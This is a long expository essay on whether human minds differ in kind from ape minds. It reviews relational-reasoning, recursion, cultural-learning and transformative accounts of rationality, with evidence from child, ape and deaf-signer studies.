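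The case of the brain-damaged man is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had spoken normally for years. It shows that a person can keep reasoning without sentences, but not that he could have learned to reason without them. Penn and colleagues reply that even if language rewires the brain during childhood, we still need to explain why it does this to humans and not to apes. They say the same about culture, because apes raised by people among books and tools do not learn to use them as children do.

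This does show that humans start out different, but the initial difference might not be a system for handling relations. Children might remember more words, or be keener to copy adults, and learn about relations as a result.

### Recursion

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that the new power might instead be *recursion*, which means applying a rule to its own output. In "the dog that chased the cat that stole the fish", for example, one clause sits inside another. Recursion lets speakers make an unlimited number of sentences from a limited stock of words. On the boldest version of the proposal, recursion is the only part of the language faculty unique to humans, and the concepts people express in language differ from those of other animals only in quantity.

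Penn and colleagues agree that other animals probably lack the kind of recursion found in language, but they object that too much else is uniquely human. People reason about hidden causes even in tasks that need no words, such as pushing food out of a tube. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch also allowed that recursion might first have evolved for some purpose other than communication. Penn and colleagues point out that human thought would then have changed before language did, and that Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch do not explain how.

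The two proposals still overlap, since the final line of the bird and dog analogy puts relations inside a relation. But the analogy needs only one level of nesting and also requires roles, whereas recursion can nest anything to any depth.

More recent experiments have challenged the recursion proposal. In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues, who included Cantlon and Piantadosi, taught people and monkeys to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, with one pair inside another, and then tested them on new combinations. Children aged three to five nested the new brackets spontaneously, and monkeys did so after extra training. In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues found that crows did about as well as the children. The lists were short, so the animals might have managed by learning which brackets come early and which come late. If they were nesting, shallow recursion is not unique to humans,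 although unlimited recursion might be.

### Can one power explain so many differences?

Replying to Penn and colleagues in the same journal, the philosophers Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers denied that uniquely human abilities have a common core. They argued that understanding other minds means working out the hidden causes of behaviour, such as beliefs and desires, and does not involve relations between relations, and that intuitive physics likewise deals with hidden forces. They thought that only analogy and some spatial reasoning clearly fit the theory, and that humans probably evolved many separate learning mechanisms.

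Penn and colleagues answered that it is wildly implausible that one species was lucky enough to evolve all these mechanisms in a few million years when no other species evolved any. They also cited studies in which children's grasp of complex relations was associated with their understanding of other minds.

Those correlations are not decisive, because both kinds of test depend on memory. The argument from luck also counts partly against Penn and colleagues, since they too say that language, social cognition and causal reasoning needed their own adaptations. If all these abilities depend on the relational system, that would explain why they appeared in the same species, but so would a general increase in memory and learning.

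### The missing relatives

In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008), like Darwin, attributes the sharpness of the gap to extinction. (An autapomorphy is a trait found in only one species of a group.) Forty thousand years ago, he writes, humans still shared the planet with Neanderthals and with *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia. Researchers have since found that *floresiensis* probably died out somewhat earlier, but this hardly affects his point. If today's apes die out as well, our great-grandchildren will compare themselves with monkeys, and the gap will look even wider.

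Archaeology largely supports him. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and their makers had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the different steps used to make stone tools at sites from all periods. Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used two to four. For more than a million years after that they used at most seven, and from about 600,000 years ago the number rose to as many as 18. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, somebody notched two logs to fit together about 476,000 years ago, before our species existed. Neanderthals glued stone tools to handles with tar made from birch bark. They also twisted fibres into strands, and three strands into cord.

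A tool with a handle is some evidence that its maker thought about roles in the abstract, because its parts have distinct functions and the maker can replace one stone edge with another. The maker must at least have planned how the parts would fit together. This is not proof of abstract thought about roles, since people can learn a craft by copying each step. Tools are also an unreliable guide to brainpower. Our own species is about 300,000 years old, but engraved patterns and beads become common only much later, and nobody thinks that brains changed each time technology did.

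Even so, the record makes a single leap from an ape's mind to a modern human's very unlikely. If the rise in complexity 600,000 years ago reflects a new mental power, Neanderthals probably had it too, because their ancestors and ours were just beginning to separate at that time. Paige and Perreault themselves attribute the rise to people building on what earlier generations had taught them.

Penn and colleagues accept most of this. They say there would be no significant discontinuity if every creature that ever lived were still alive. They also concede that "Darwin's Triumph" would have been a better title for their article than "Darwin's Mistake", since Darwin too believed that our ancestors' minds had surpassed those of apes before speech began. But extinction does not explain what changed as human minds evolved. The intermediate species may have had the same abilities as apes to a greater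 degree, or an early form of a new ability.

### Upbringing and fair tests

Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, uses a riddle to illustrate his point about missing experiences. He describes a creature that cannot speak, moves clumsily and shows no sign of reasoning about relations, then reveals that it could be a newly hatched pigeon or a newborn baby. The baby goes on to have years of experiences that the pigeon never has.

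Penn and colleagues reply that every brain needs the right environment, but some apes, dolphins and parrots have had upbringings as intensive as a child's and still fall far short of an average five-year-old. This is a good answer about the gap as a whole, but a weaker one about any particular test, because an animal may have missed the one kind of experience that would have helped.

Wasserman also asks how human minds can differ in kind from animal minds if they differ only in how closely they approximate a symbol system. Penn and colleagues answer that a difference of degree in the machinery can produce a difference of kind in what it does. That sounds like Adler's example of ice and water, but they place the difference somewhere between superficial and radical. They don't call it superficial because they think human brains differ from others in organisation, not just in a single quantity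 such as size.

Several critics complained that nothing an animal did could prove the theory wrong, so Penn and colleagues listed experiments that could. In one, an animal watches somebody open a box by pressing three buttons in the order 2-1-3. It then gets a box with three bolts and has to pull them out in the same order.

Another uses a task that David Shanks and Richard Darby designed for people. Signals A and B each lead to nothing, but together they bring a reward. C and D each bring a reward, but together they lead to nothing. The learner also finds out that E and F each bring a reward, then sees them together for the first time. A learner who has grasped the rule that a pair always does the opposite of its members expects nothing, while one who goes by resemblance expects a reward, since both signals have brought one before.

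In 2015 Elisabeth Maes and colleagues gave versions of this task to people, rats and pigeons. The people followed the rule, and the rats and pigeons went by resemblance, as Penn and colleagues would predict. But Andy Wills and colleagues had found in 2011 that people also went by resemblance if they had to do a second mental task at the same time. These people still had their human system for handling relations, but they had less attention and memory to spare for it. So the rats and pigeons might lack such a system, or they might have one but too little attention and memory to use it.

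## The view that language and culture build the higher faculties

Penn and colleagues think evolution gave humans a new mental system. Other psychologists think each child has to build the equivalent after birth, with years of help from other people. On their view, a newborn has much the same capacities as a young ape, apart from some differences in temperament, attention and memory. Conversation, teaching and shared activities then turn these capacities into abstraction, reflective judgement and social cognition.

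### Speech turned inward

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave this view its classic form in *Thought and Language* (1934), published shortly after his death. He argued that thinking and speaking have separate roots. In experiments by Wolfgang Köhler, chimpanzees had stacked boxes to reach a banana, so they could solve problems without words. They also cried out often, but their cries expressed excitement and did not name anything. Human babies are similar at first. At about age two, Vygotsky thought, the two abilities combine, and children begin to ask for the names of things and to use words for thinking.

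Young children often talk aloud to themselves while they play. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget took this for a sign of immaturity that later dies out, but Vygotsky thought it turns into silent thought. A boy doing a jigsaw first follows his mother's advice to look for the corners, later tells himself aloud to do so, and finally just thinks it. To test the idea, Vygotsky and his colleagues made tasks harder, for example by leaving a child without a pencil of the right colour, and found that children then talked to themselves almost twice as much. Children talked to themselves much less when the other children around them were deaf or spoke a foreign language, which suggests that this kind of speech grows out of conversation.

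Vygotsky concluded that every higher mental function appears twice, first between people and then inside the child. Reflective judgement is the most natural example, since a girl whose brother keeps asking how she knows things can learn to ask herself the same question. If that is how reflection starts, premise 2 leaves out other people's questions, which the child combines with her own simple capacities.

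Human thought cannot consist entirely of silent speech, since the brain-damaged man could still reason without sentences, but he may have needed speech to learn how.

### Shared goals and shared attention

Vygotsky did not explain why conversation has this effect on children but not on chimpanzees. Michael Tomasello, who spent many years comparing the two in Leipzig, thinks the answer is *shared intentionality*, the ability and desire to form goals and pay attention jointly with someone else. Two people carrying a table have a joint goal because each intends that they carry it together, whereas two strangers who run to the same tree when it starts raining merely have the same goal. A father and baby attend jointly to a dog when both look at it and each is aware that they are looking at it together. Babies begin to do this at around nine to twelve months, when they look back and forth between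 a toy and an adult, and point at things just to share their interest in them.

Tomasello believes that the higher faculties grow out of shared attention and joint tasks. Two people looking at the same thing may see it differently, which introduces a child to the idea of a point of view and eventually of a false belief. Partners in a task can swap jobs, so the child learns to think of a job separately from whoever is doing it. The ability to think about roles, which Penn and colleagues regard as uniquely human, might therefore come from working together. Partners who disagree also have to give each other reasons, and a child who has learned to do that can start assessing her own reasons.

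In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult play with toddlers and with three young human-raised chimpanzees. In one game, two players bounced a block on a small trampoline by holding it from opposite sides. When the adult suddenly stopped, the toddlers usually tried to get him to start again, but the chimpanzees never did. Tomasello would expect this, but three chimpanzees are a very small sample, and they may have cared less about the game.

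### Mechanisms learned from others

Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, argues that much less of the human mind is inborn. Her model is reading. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for us to have evolved genes for reading, yet literate adults have brain areas that specialise in print. Children acquire this mechanism from people who already have it. Heyes thinks that imitation, mind-reading and language are *cognitive gadgets* of the same kind, which children learn from others using much more general abilities.

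Imitation is her most detailed case. A boy who copies a man clasping his hands behind his back cannot see his own hands, so he needs some way of matching what he sees to the movement he should make. On her account, association alone can provide this. When a baby watches his own hand close on a rattle, his brain links the sight of grasping to the command for it. He can't watch his own face, but his parents often copy his expressions, so he sees a smile just as he smiles. Mirrors, dances and clapping games provide more such links. Once he has enough of them, he can copy a new routine by using them in sequence.

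Several experiments support her. Adults do not usually imitate a robot's movements, but they do after brief training in which they and the robot make the same movements together. People who have learned a sequence of key presses by watching cannot reproduce it with their hands crossed, as one would expect if they had linked particular sights to particular muscles. A large study in 2016 also undermined the main evidence for an inborn ability, since newborns did not copy any of the 11 gestures tested. But late development does not prove that an ability is learned. Berio and Moore (2023), in *Great ape enculturation studies*, point out that children start walking only at about twelve months and benefit from practice, yet nobody doubts that humans evolved to walk.

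The history of reading suggests that a skill passed on by teaching may not need a first teacher who already had it in full. Writing began with tallies and pictures, which people could use before anyone could read, and later generations improved on them. Heyes supposes that better ways of imitating, or of talking about minds, spread in a similar way, because the people who had them attracted more pupils or belonged to groups that did better.

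| | Mostly inborn | Mostly built with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Vygotsky | Practical intelligence and basic attention and memory, much as in apes | Thinking in words, concepts, deliberate control of attention and memory |
| Tomasello | Imitation, simple mind-reading, and the drive to share goals and attention | Language, giving reasons, understanding false beliefs |
| Heyes | Friendliness, a liking for faces and voices, faster learning, more self-control and working memory | Imitation, mind-reading, language |

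Heyes's list of inborn differences is close to what Cantlon and Piantadosi call greater capacity, plus a more sociable temperament. The inborn differences Tomasello proposes are closer to a new mental power, although a social one.

### How a child learns to read minds

Mind-reading here means ascribing thoughts and feelings to people. In a typical test, a child hears that Maxi put his chocolate in a cupboard and went out, and that his mother then moved it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. In Western countries, most three-year-olds say the drawer and most five-year-olds say the cupboard. On Heyes's account, children get there as follows:

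1. Newborns turn to follow face-like patterns, and suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. These preferences are inborn.
2. Eye contact often leads to something pleasant, and there is often something interesting where an adult is looking. Simple reward learning therefore teaches babies to follow people's gaze, beginning at two to four months.
3. By the end of their first year, infants look back at the adult's face to check that they have found the right object. They also come to expect certain outcomes from certain actions. This is enough for learning to talk, although they have no idea of belief yet.
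4. Adults explain behaviour with words such as "want", "think" and "forget", and tell stories about people who make mistakes. The child learns the words and the patterns that go with them, for instance that people look for things where they last saw them.
5. At four or five, the child can predict what somebody with a false belief will do. She goes on improving through conversation and fiction, and later passes the skill on.

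Deaf children provide the best test of the fourth step. Most have hearing parents who do not sign fluently, so they miss years of conversation although they see plenty of behaviour. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that 65 per cent of a group of signing deaf children aged 8 to 13 failed a false-belief test. In a 2007 study, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children. Those with hearing parents lagged behind hearing children, even on tests that required very little language. Deafness itself is not the cause, because the children with deaf parents, who had signed from birth, did as well as hearing children.

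Heyes relies on a case from Nicaragua, where deaf people developed a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first group learned it when it had very few signs for mental states, and a second group, about ten years younger, learned a richer version. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that the younger group did better on a false-belief test. If people worked out what beliefs are by introspection or by observing others, the older group should have done better, since they had ten more years to do it. Over the next two years some of the older signers learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

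This is strong evidence that people need conversation to understand false beliefs. It does not settle the dispute between Heyes and Tomasello, however, because Tomasello agrees that false beliefs require conversation. They disagree about earlier steps, such as understanding what other people see and want, and the older signers had presumably learned a good deal about these without many words for them.

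Heyes also cites a finding that identical twins aged five are no more alike in mind-reading than fraternal twins. But twin studies only help explain differences between people. For example, most differences in the number of legs people have come from accidents and illness, although people normally have two because of their genes.

Evidence that babies understand false beliefs before they can talk would count against Heyes's account. In some experiments, infants and apes have looked towards the place where a mistaken person would search. Heyes answers that a simpler process could guide their eyes, and notes that giving adults a second task disrupts their considered judgements about beliefs but not their automatic responses. The infant results are also in doubt because several laboratories have failed to repeat them.

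Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, reject the comparison with literacy. It does seem to fail in one respect, since many societies have lived without writing but nobody has found one without some understanding of minds. In Samoa, though, where many adults think it improper to speculate about other people's thoughts, Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found in 2013 that most children did not pass a false-belief test until they were about eight. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* argues that such variation between cultures is hard to explain if mind-reading is purely inborn, and that the similarities are hard to explain if it is purely cultural. An inborn interest in what people see and want, combined with a learned concept of belief, would fit both facts.

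### Comparing children with apes

If humans evolved special abilities for learning from others, small children should outdo apes at social tasks before they outdo them at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Tomasello was one of the researchers. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as its hiding place moved, or telling from a noise where it was. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what somebody had tried and failed to do. The average percentages of correct responses were:

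| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children averaged 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36 per cent. Tomasello and Moll (2010) infer that humans do not simply have more general intelligence, because then the children would have been equally far ahead on both kinds of task.

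The scores on individual tasks make this less convincing. Much of the social gap comes from social learning, which the researchers measured with only three trials. Without it, the children would average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees 49. The tie on causality depends on a single trial, in which only 23 per cent of the children managed to use a stick to get a reward that was out of reach, compared with 74 per cent of the chimpanzees. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged about 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including thoughts, a view close to that of Penn and colleagues.

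The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, whereas a toddler's memory still has years to grow. Humans could therefore have far more capacity as adults, even though the toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks.

### Were the tests fair?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that this study and eight others like it cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things, and most of the apes had not. Researchers recruited children mainly through advertisements but took whatever apes an institution had. They also tested the apes in cages. (In Herrmann's study the children, too, faced the experimenter through a window, but they had a parent with them.)

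Procedures also often differed. In one of the nine studies, one-year-olds pointed at toys less than two metres away, while apes walked up to food six metres away before gesturing. The researchers concluded that only humans communicate from a distance in this way. When Leavens and colleagues put food at distances more like the children's, about half of 166 chimpanzees gestured from where they were, as had about half of the children.

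Tomasello's group had already answered similar criticisms. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected that the apes had to deal with another species and got no spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most such handicaps would affect physical tasks too, so they could not explain why the apes fell behind only on social ones. A human tester might matter more for social tasks, but the children were shyer than the apes, and bolder apes did no better on those tasks. Tomasello and Call (2008) added that captive apes do not seem to have fewer skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans may have more.

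This reply works well against the objections about cages and strangers, but not against the one about upbringing. Years of watching people point would help an ape with the social tasks and hardly at all with the physical ones, so a difference in upbringing could produce the pattern in the results. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave similar tests to apes that had grown up communicating closely with people. These apes did better than other captive apes, especially on communication, and about as well as the children in Herrmann's study. So the original comparison does not show that a two-year-old's social abilities are inborn. This weakens Tomasello's version of the cultural view more than Heyes's. Leavens and colleagues go further and compare explaining behaviour by unseen mental states to explaining it by demons, but scientists often test claims about things they cannot observe directly.

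### Apes raised among people

The more upbringing matters, the harder it is to explain why apes raised among people do not develop human minds. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee named Gua alongside their baby son Donald, and continued for nine months. Gua was at first better than Donald at following spoken requests, but she never said a word. Donald learned to bark for food as she did.

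Later projects lasted longer and achieved more. The bonobo Kanzi grew up watching people teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pointing at symbols on a board. He picked up the system without training and used 30 or 40 symbols daily. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that he had responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. Berio and Moore describe how he put a tomato in some oil when told to, and poured oil on the tomato when the request was reversed. But if someone asked for the tomato *and* the oil, he usually brought only one. Remembering two nouns can't have been the whole problem, since the other requests also had two. Kanzi's grammar stopped developing at about the stage where a three-year-old's starts to develop rapidly.

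Learning symbols from humans can change what an ape can do. Sheba, a chimpanzee that learned numerals in Sarah Boysen's laboratory, could add up small numbers of hidden oranges without any training in addition. In another task, a chimpanzee that pointed at one of two amounts of food received the other. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger amount, but when Boysen replaced the food with numerals, they could choose the smaller number. This is a clear case of simple capacities producing a new ability when combined with a cultural tool, so it counts against premise 2.

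Berio and Moore conclude that apes raised among people become better at imitating and at understanding pointing, probably because they learn to pay more attention to what people do. This favours Heyes's view, since neither skill seems to require a special human adaptation. Yet there is little evidence of joint attention even in these apes, as Tomasello would predict, and Kanzi's limits suggest some inborn difference that affects grammar. That difference could be specific to language, or it could be in working memory.

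Culture alone therefore cannot explain the whole gap. But if apes fall short because they have less memory or less interest in other people, the first half of premise 4 is false, and their failure does not show that simple capacities, as humans have them, would not be enough.

### Culture that accumulates

Small inborn differences could have large effects if culture magnifies them over many generations. Researchers call culture *cumulative* when each generation improves on what it inherited. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often could not find food or make clothes where local people had lived for thousands of years. Children also depend on inherited knowledge. According to Laland and Seed, two-year-olds quickly learn to use tools by watching others, but children left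 to make a tool such as a wire hook on their own do no better than some animals until they are eight or nine.

These examples do more to explain what people know than how they think. The explorers could not catch a seal, but they could abstract and weigh reasons as well as anybody. Heyes needs the stronger claim that culture also supplies mental mechanisms, and counting is a good example. Condillac's statue needed signs for large numbers. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues found that the Pirahã could match a row of objects exactly while they could see it, but made mistakes once the researchers hid it.

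Chimpanzees and bumblebees seem able to learn from others what they would not invent alone, which many researchers used to think only humans could do. In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 sanctuary chimpanzees a machine that released peanuts if they held a drawer open, put a ball in and closed it. None worked it out in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to use the machine. In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although none had solved it alone. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman suggested that human culture is special because it can keep developing without limit, not because it accumulates.

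An experiment by Lewis Dean and colleagues in 2012 indicates that teaching, copying and sharing sustain cumulative culture. They gave groups of three- and four-year-olds and groups of chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. Many of the children reached the final stage within two and a half hours, but only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours. The children who got further had copied more and had received more instruction and more stickers from other children. The chimpanzees did not teach each other or share what they won.

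One human-raised ape did pass on some of what she had learned. Washoe, a chimpanzee that used well over a hundred signs, adopted an infant called Loulis in 1979. For five years, people avoided nearly all signing around him, but he still learned about fifty signs from Washoe and the other chimpanzees. Critics question how many of these were really words. Even if all of them were, the number of signs fell by more than half in one generation.

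## The view that reason changes the whole mind

The theories so far differ on what humans have that apes lack, but most of them imply that humans still have an ape's mind with something added. Penn and colleagues explicitly say that the older systems keep working beneath the new one. Defenders of the transformative view think this picture is wrong whatever is added, because reason also changes how humans perceive and what they want.

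*Additive Theories of Rationality*, by the philosopher Matthew Boyle (2012), contrasts the two pictures. An additive theorist first explains perceiving and desiring without mentioning reasons, then adds a separate power that monitors and regulates the beliefs and actions that result. Gareth Evans, for example, thought that information from the senses guides behaviour in much the same way in humans and animals, but that in humans it also feeds a system that reasons and applies concepts. David Velleman gave a similar account of action. People have many motives that could also move an animal, and a further desire to do what makes sense to them, which strengthens some of those motives and restrains others.

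Johann Gottfried Herder rejected this kind of account in 1772. He thought that all human powers develop in a different direction from those of animals, so a human being cannot have merely animal senses or drives. McLear (2022), in *Rationality*, quotes him as arguing that humans have neither more of the powers that animals have nor an extra one. John McDowell has done the most among recent philosophers to revive the idea. He holds that an adult's perception already involves concepts before she makes any judgement about what she sees. Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, compares reason on the additive view to frosting on a plain cupcake, and on the transformative view to chocolate baked into the cake.

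Boyle finds the idea in Aristotle, who held that two species of a genus differ in the very thing they share. Humans and dogs are both animals, but being an animal is different for each. In a companion paper, *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012), Boyle describes a long tradition of thinkers who denied that reason just adds one more power to the mind. They held that calling humans rational describes how humans have all their mental powers. McLear points out that, on this view, no single sense of "perceive" covers both humans and apes.

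### The interaction problem

Suppose a girl picks up a straight stick to fish her ball out of a pond. When she puts it in the water, it looks bent at the surface, and she wants to throw it away and find a better one. Then she remembers that water bends light, judges that the stick is straight, and keeps it.

An animal can cope with the bending of light without judging anything. Archerfish knock insects off leaves by spitting water at them, and they allow for refraction when they aim from below the surface. The girl does something else. She treats the look of the stick as a reason to think it is bent, and decides that it is a bad reason. Boyle doubts that she could do this if her seeing were just like an animal's. His argument goes roughly as follows:

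1. If the additive view is true, the girl's seeing is of the same kind as an animal's, and a full description of it need not mention reasons.
2. Her reasoning is a separate power, so what she sees can affect it in only two ways. It can simply cause her to believe something, or she can notice that she is having a certain experience and draw a conclusion from that fact.
3. If the experience simply causes a belief that the stick is bent, she just finds herself with the belief and has no reason for it that she could recognise and assess.
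4. If she draws a conclusion from the fact that she is having the experience, she is using her eyes as a mechanic uses a gauge. But people normally see how things are without first studying their own experiences.
5. Therefore the additive view cannot explain how seeing something ordinarily gives people a reason to believe it.

The same goes for desire. The girl wanted to throw the stick away because it looked useless, and she stopped wanting to when she realised it wasn't. But on the additive view, her wish is an impulse that her reason can only strengthen or resist.

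Boyle compares this to the difficulty Descartes had in explaining how mind and body could affect each other if they were separate substances. Additive theorists can explain how seeing causally affects reasoning, since both go on in one brain, but they still have to explain how seeing can supply reasoning with reasons. Hubert Dreyfus, whom Ward counts as an additive theorist, admitted that he had this problem.

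Additive theorists can also cite the stick in their defence, because it still looks bent after the girl has judged it straight. Evans made the same observation about other illusions. This is as one would expect if seeing were a separate process that reason cannot affect. Defenders of the transformative view reply that reason doesn't have to change how things look. The girl only has to be able to consider how the stick looks, then accept or reject that appearance. Ward calls such experiences "potential food for thought", and adds that they are so even before anyone thinks about them.

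This reply makes the view more plausible but also weaker. Ward argues that an animal's experiences cannot have a form that the animal could think, because it is not a thinker. But a printed page is readable only to someone who knows the alphabet, though the ink is the same for everyone. Likewise, a girl and an ape might have the same experience and differ only in what they can do with it. Additive theorists could then reject step 2 and say that seeing delivers information in a form that a reasoning system, once there is one, can use directly. They would still have to explain what that form is, but Boyle has not shown that they cannot.

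### The unity problem

Boyle's other argument concerns the word "I". The girl thinks, "I see a bent stick, but I know it is straight," and uses the same word for the one who sees and the one who knows. In outline:

1. If the additive view is true, an animal side of the girl sees a bent stick and wants to throw it away, and a reasoning side monitors and corrects the animal side.
2. The one who thinks "I" is the reasoner, because thinking is the reasoning side's work.
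3. The reasoner knows about the seeing and wanting as an overseer, much as a rider knows that her horse has seen something and wants to bolt.
4. A rider calls her horse "it". The girl should therefore think, "It sees a bent stick," and would need some further ground for saying "I".
5. But she needs no such ground, since nobody has to find out that they are the one looking through their own eyes.

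Descartes had this problem too. He insisted that he was not in his body as a sailor is in a ship, because a sailor only notices damage to the ship, whereas he felt pain when his body was injured. His critics thought his theory did not entitle him to this claim.

The second step is the easiest to deny. When the girl says "I", she can mean the whole girl, who sees with one part of her brain and reasons with another, just as she walks with her legs and digests with her stomach. Boyle could answer that she needs evidence to know that she is digesting, such as a rumbling stomach or a biology lesson, but needs none to know that she is seeing. Additive theorists can explain this difference by how she is wired, since vision feeds directly into her reasoning and digestion does not. That explains why she says "I" without checking. Boyle also wants to know what entitles her to say it, but it is not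 obvious that there is anything more to explain.

Both arguments are strongest against theories that treat reason as a supervisor, such as those of Evans and Velleman. They are weak against Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, which adds no supervisor and holds that every part of the primate mind expanded at once.

### What the view implies about origins

Someone who accepts Boyle's arguments can still believe that human minds evolved, because they concern what human perception is, not how it came about. McDowell writes that upbringing develops potentialities people have from birth and need not introduce any "non-animal ingredient". Herder was looking for a secular explanation of how language began.

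The view changes what an evolutionary account has to explain. Bats descend from mammals that walked or climbed on their front limbs, and the finger bones themselves became long and thin, so describing what was added to a paw would not explain the wing. On this view, a history of reason would similarly have to describe a series of whole minds in which perceiving and wanting changed along with thinking.

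This view conflicts with the first half of premise 4 in the argument from apes. It also conflicts with the empiricists' simplest account, in which evolution or culture combines the old capacities in new ways without changing them.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could describe the stages by which thought arose. His essay "Rational Animals" (1982) discusses a dog that chases a cat. The cat escapes up a maple, but the dog barks up at an oak. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson saw no way to decide whether the dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. He thought that the dog would need many other beliefs about trees to have any definite belief about one, and that its behavior gives us no grounds for ascribing them to it.

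In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies considers the argument from surprise the strongest of Davidson's arguments. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised. Davidson took this to mean the man realises his belief was false, so he must have the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false. Davidson thought a creature can get this idea only by communicating with another about things they both respond to. He concluded that animals without language have no beliefs.

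If thoughts come only in large connected sets, no creature can begin with just one. The lecture notes *Davidson's Challenge* quote a remark Davidson published in 1999, that we have ways of describing mindless nature and ways of describing thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". He meant that a word such as "believes" implies too much about the intermediate stages, while the language of physics or biology implies too little. He did not deny that children and species pass from having no thoughts to having them.

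Davidson's argument from surprise is weak, though. A dog that finds its bowl empty can be startled because it expected food, without having any idea of what an expectation is. Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, also finds the argument unconvincing, although he accepts that Davidson's other points restrict us to ascribing simple thoughts to animals. Roskies considers three meanings of "concept of belief", from a full understanding of other minds to a bare sense that the world exists independently of oneself, and doesn't think any of them makes the argument work. Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, suggests that Davidson's notion of thought suits questions about knowledge but not questions about how thought emerged.

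Several accounts also describe intermediate stages. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, proposes that animals occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons that they cannot carry over to other situations. Boysen's chimpanzees, which chose wisely with numerals but not with food, fit this description, and chimpanzees that revise a choice when they get better evidence may fit it too. Hutto and Satne (2018), in *Demystifying Davidson*, draw on radical enactivism, whose supporters hold that the simplest minds respond to things without representing them as being one way or another. Heyes's account of mind-reading includes a stage before infants have any idea of belief. These descriptions are rough, but they cast doubt on the claim that intermediate stages cannot be described.

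### Animals, infants and other people

The talk abstract *Transformative Theories of Rationality* objects directly to Boyle's view. It distinguishes coming to know something by seeing it from reflecting on what one sees and treating it as evidence. The speaker argues that if a dog does not see its bowl in exactly the sense that its owner does, it does not see the bowl at all. But some animals clearly perceive things, so reason cannot have changed what perceiving is.

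Boyle's side can reply that apes and humans might both perceive only in a general sense, just as oaks and cows both reproduce but in very different ways. But apes and humans must share much more than that. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys and discovered how it detects edges, and much of what they found holds for people. James Conant, another defender of the transformative view, accepts that an animal's sensory equipment may be physiologically indistinguishable from ours in countless respects. The difference must then lie largely in how the rest of the mind uses sensory information, which an additive theorist could accept.

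Babies also pose a difficulty, because they see long before they can weigh reasons. It would be odd if a child swapped one kind of sight for another when she began to reason. Transformative theorists can say that she has human sight from the start, in an unfinished form. This is harder to say of people who will never be able to reason or who have lost the ability through dementia. Tumulty (2008) finds in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons* that McDowell's account of experience does not easily apply to them.

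Boyle has since moved somewhat closer to his critics. According to Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle's later book *Transparency and Reflection* treats a basic self-awareness as part of every human mind, but the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. Roessler calls this an additive element and wonders whether it fits the rest of the book.

### Unreflective skill

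People do most things without reflecting. Dreyfus argued that skilled action depends on abilities we share with animals and infants, and that thinking interferes with it. One of his examples was the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, whose throwing got much worse once he began paying attention to how he threw. Dreyfus inferred that reflection had brought in a different sort of mental content from what had guided Knoblauch before.

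McDowell replied that the content could be the same in both cases. Knoblauch could see that the situation called for a throw to first base. He threw well when he let this guide him and badly when he stopped to think about it. Ward agrees and says the same about leaping for a frisbee alongside his dog Nelly. Neither of them reflects, but Ward could explain why the frisbee's position made that jump a good idea.

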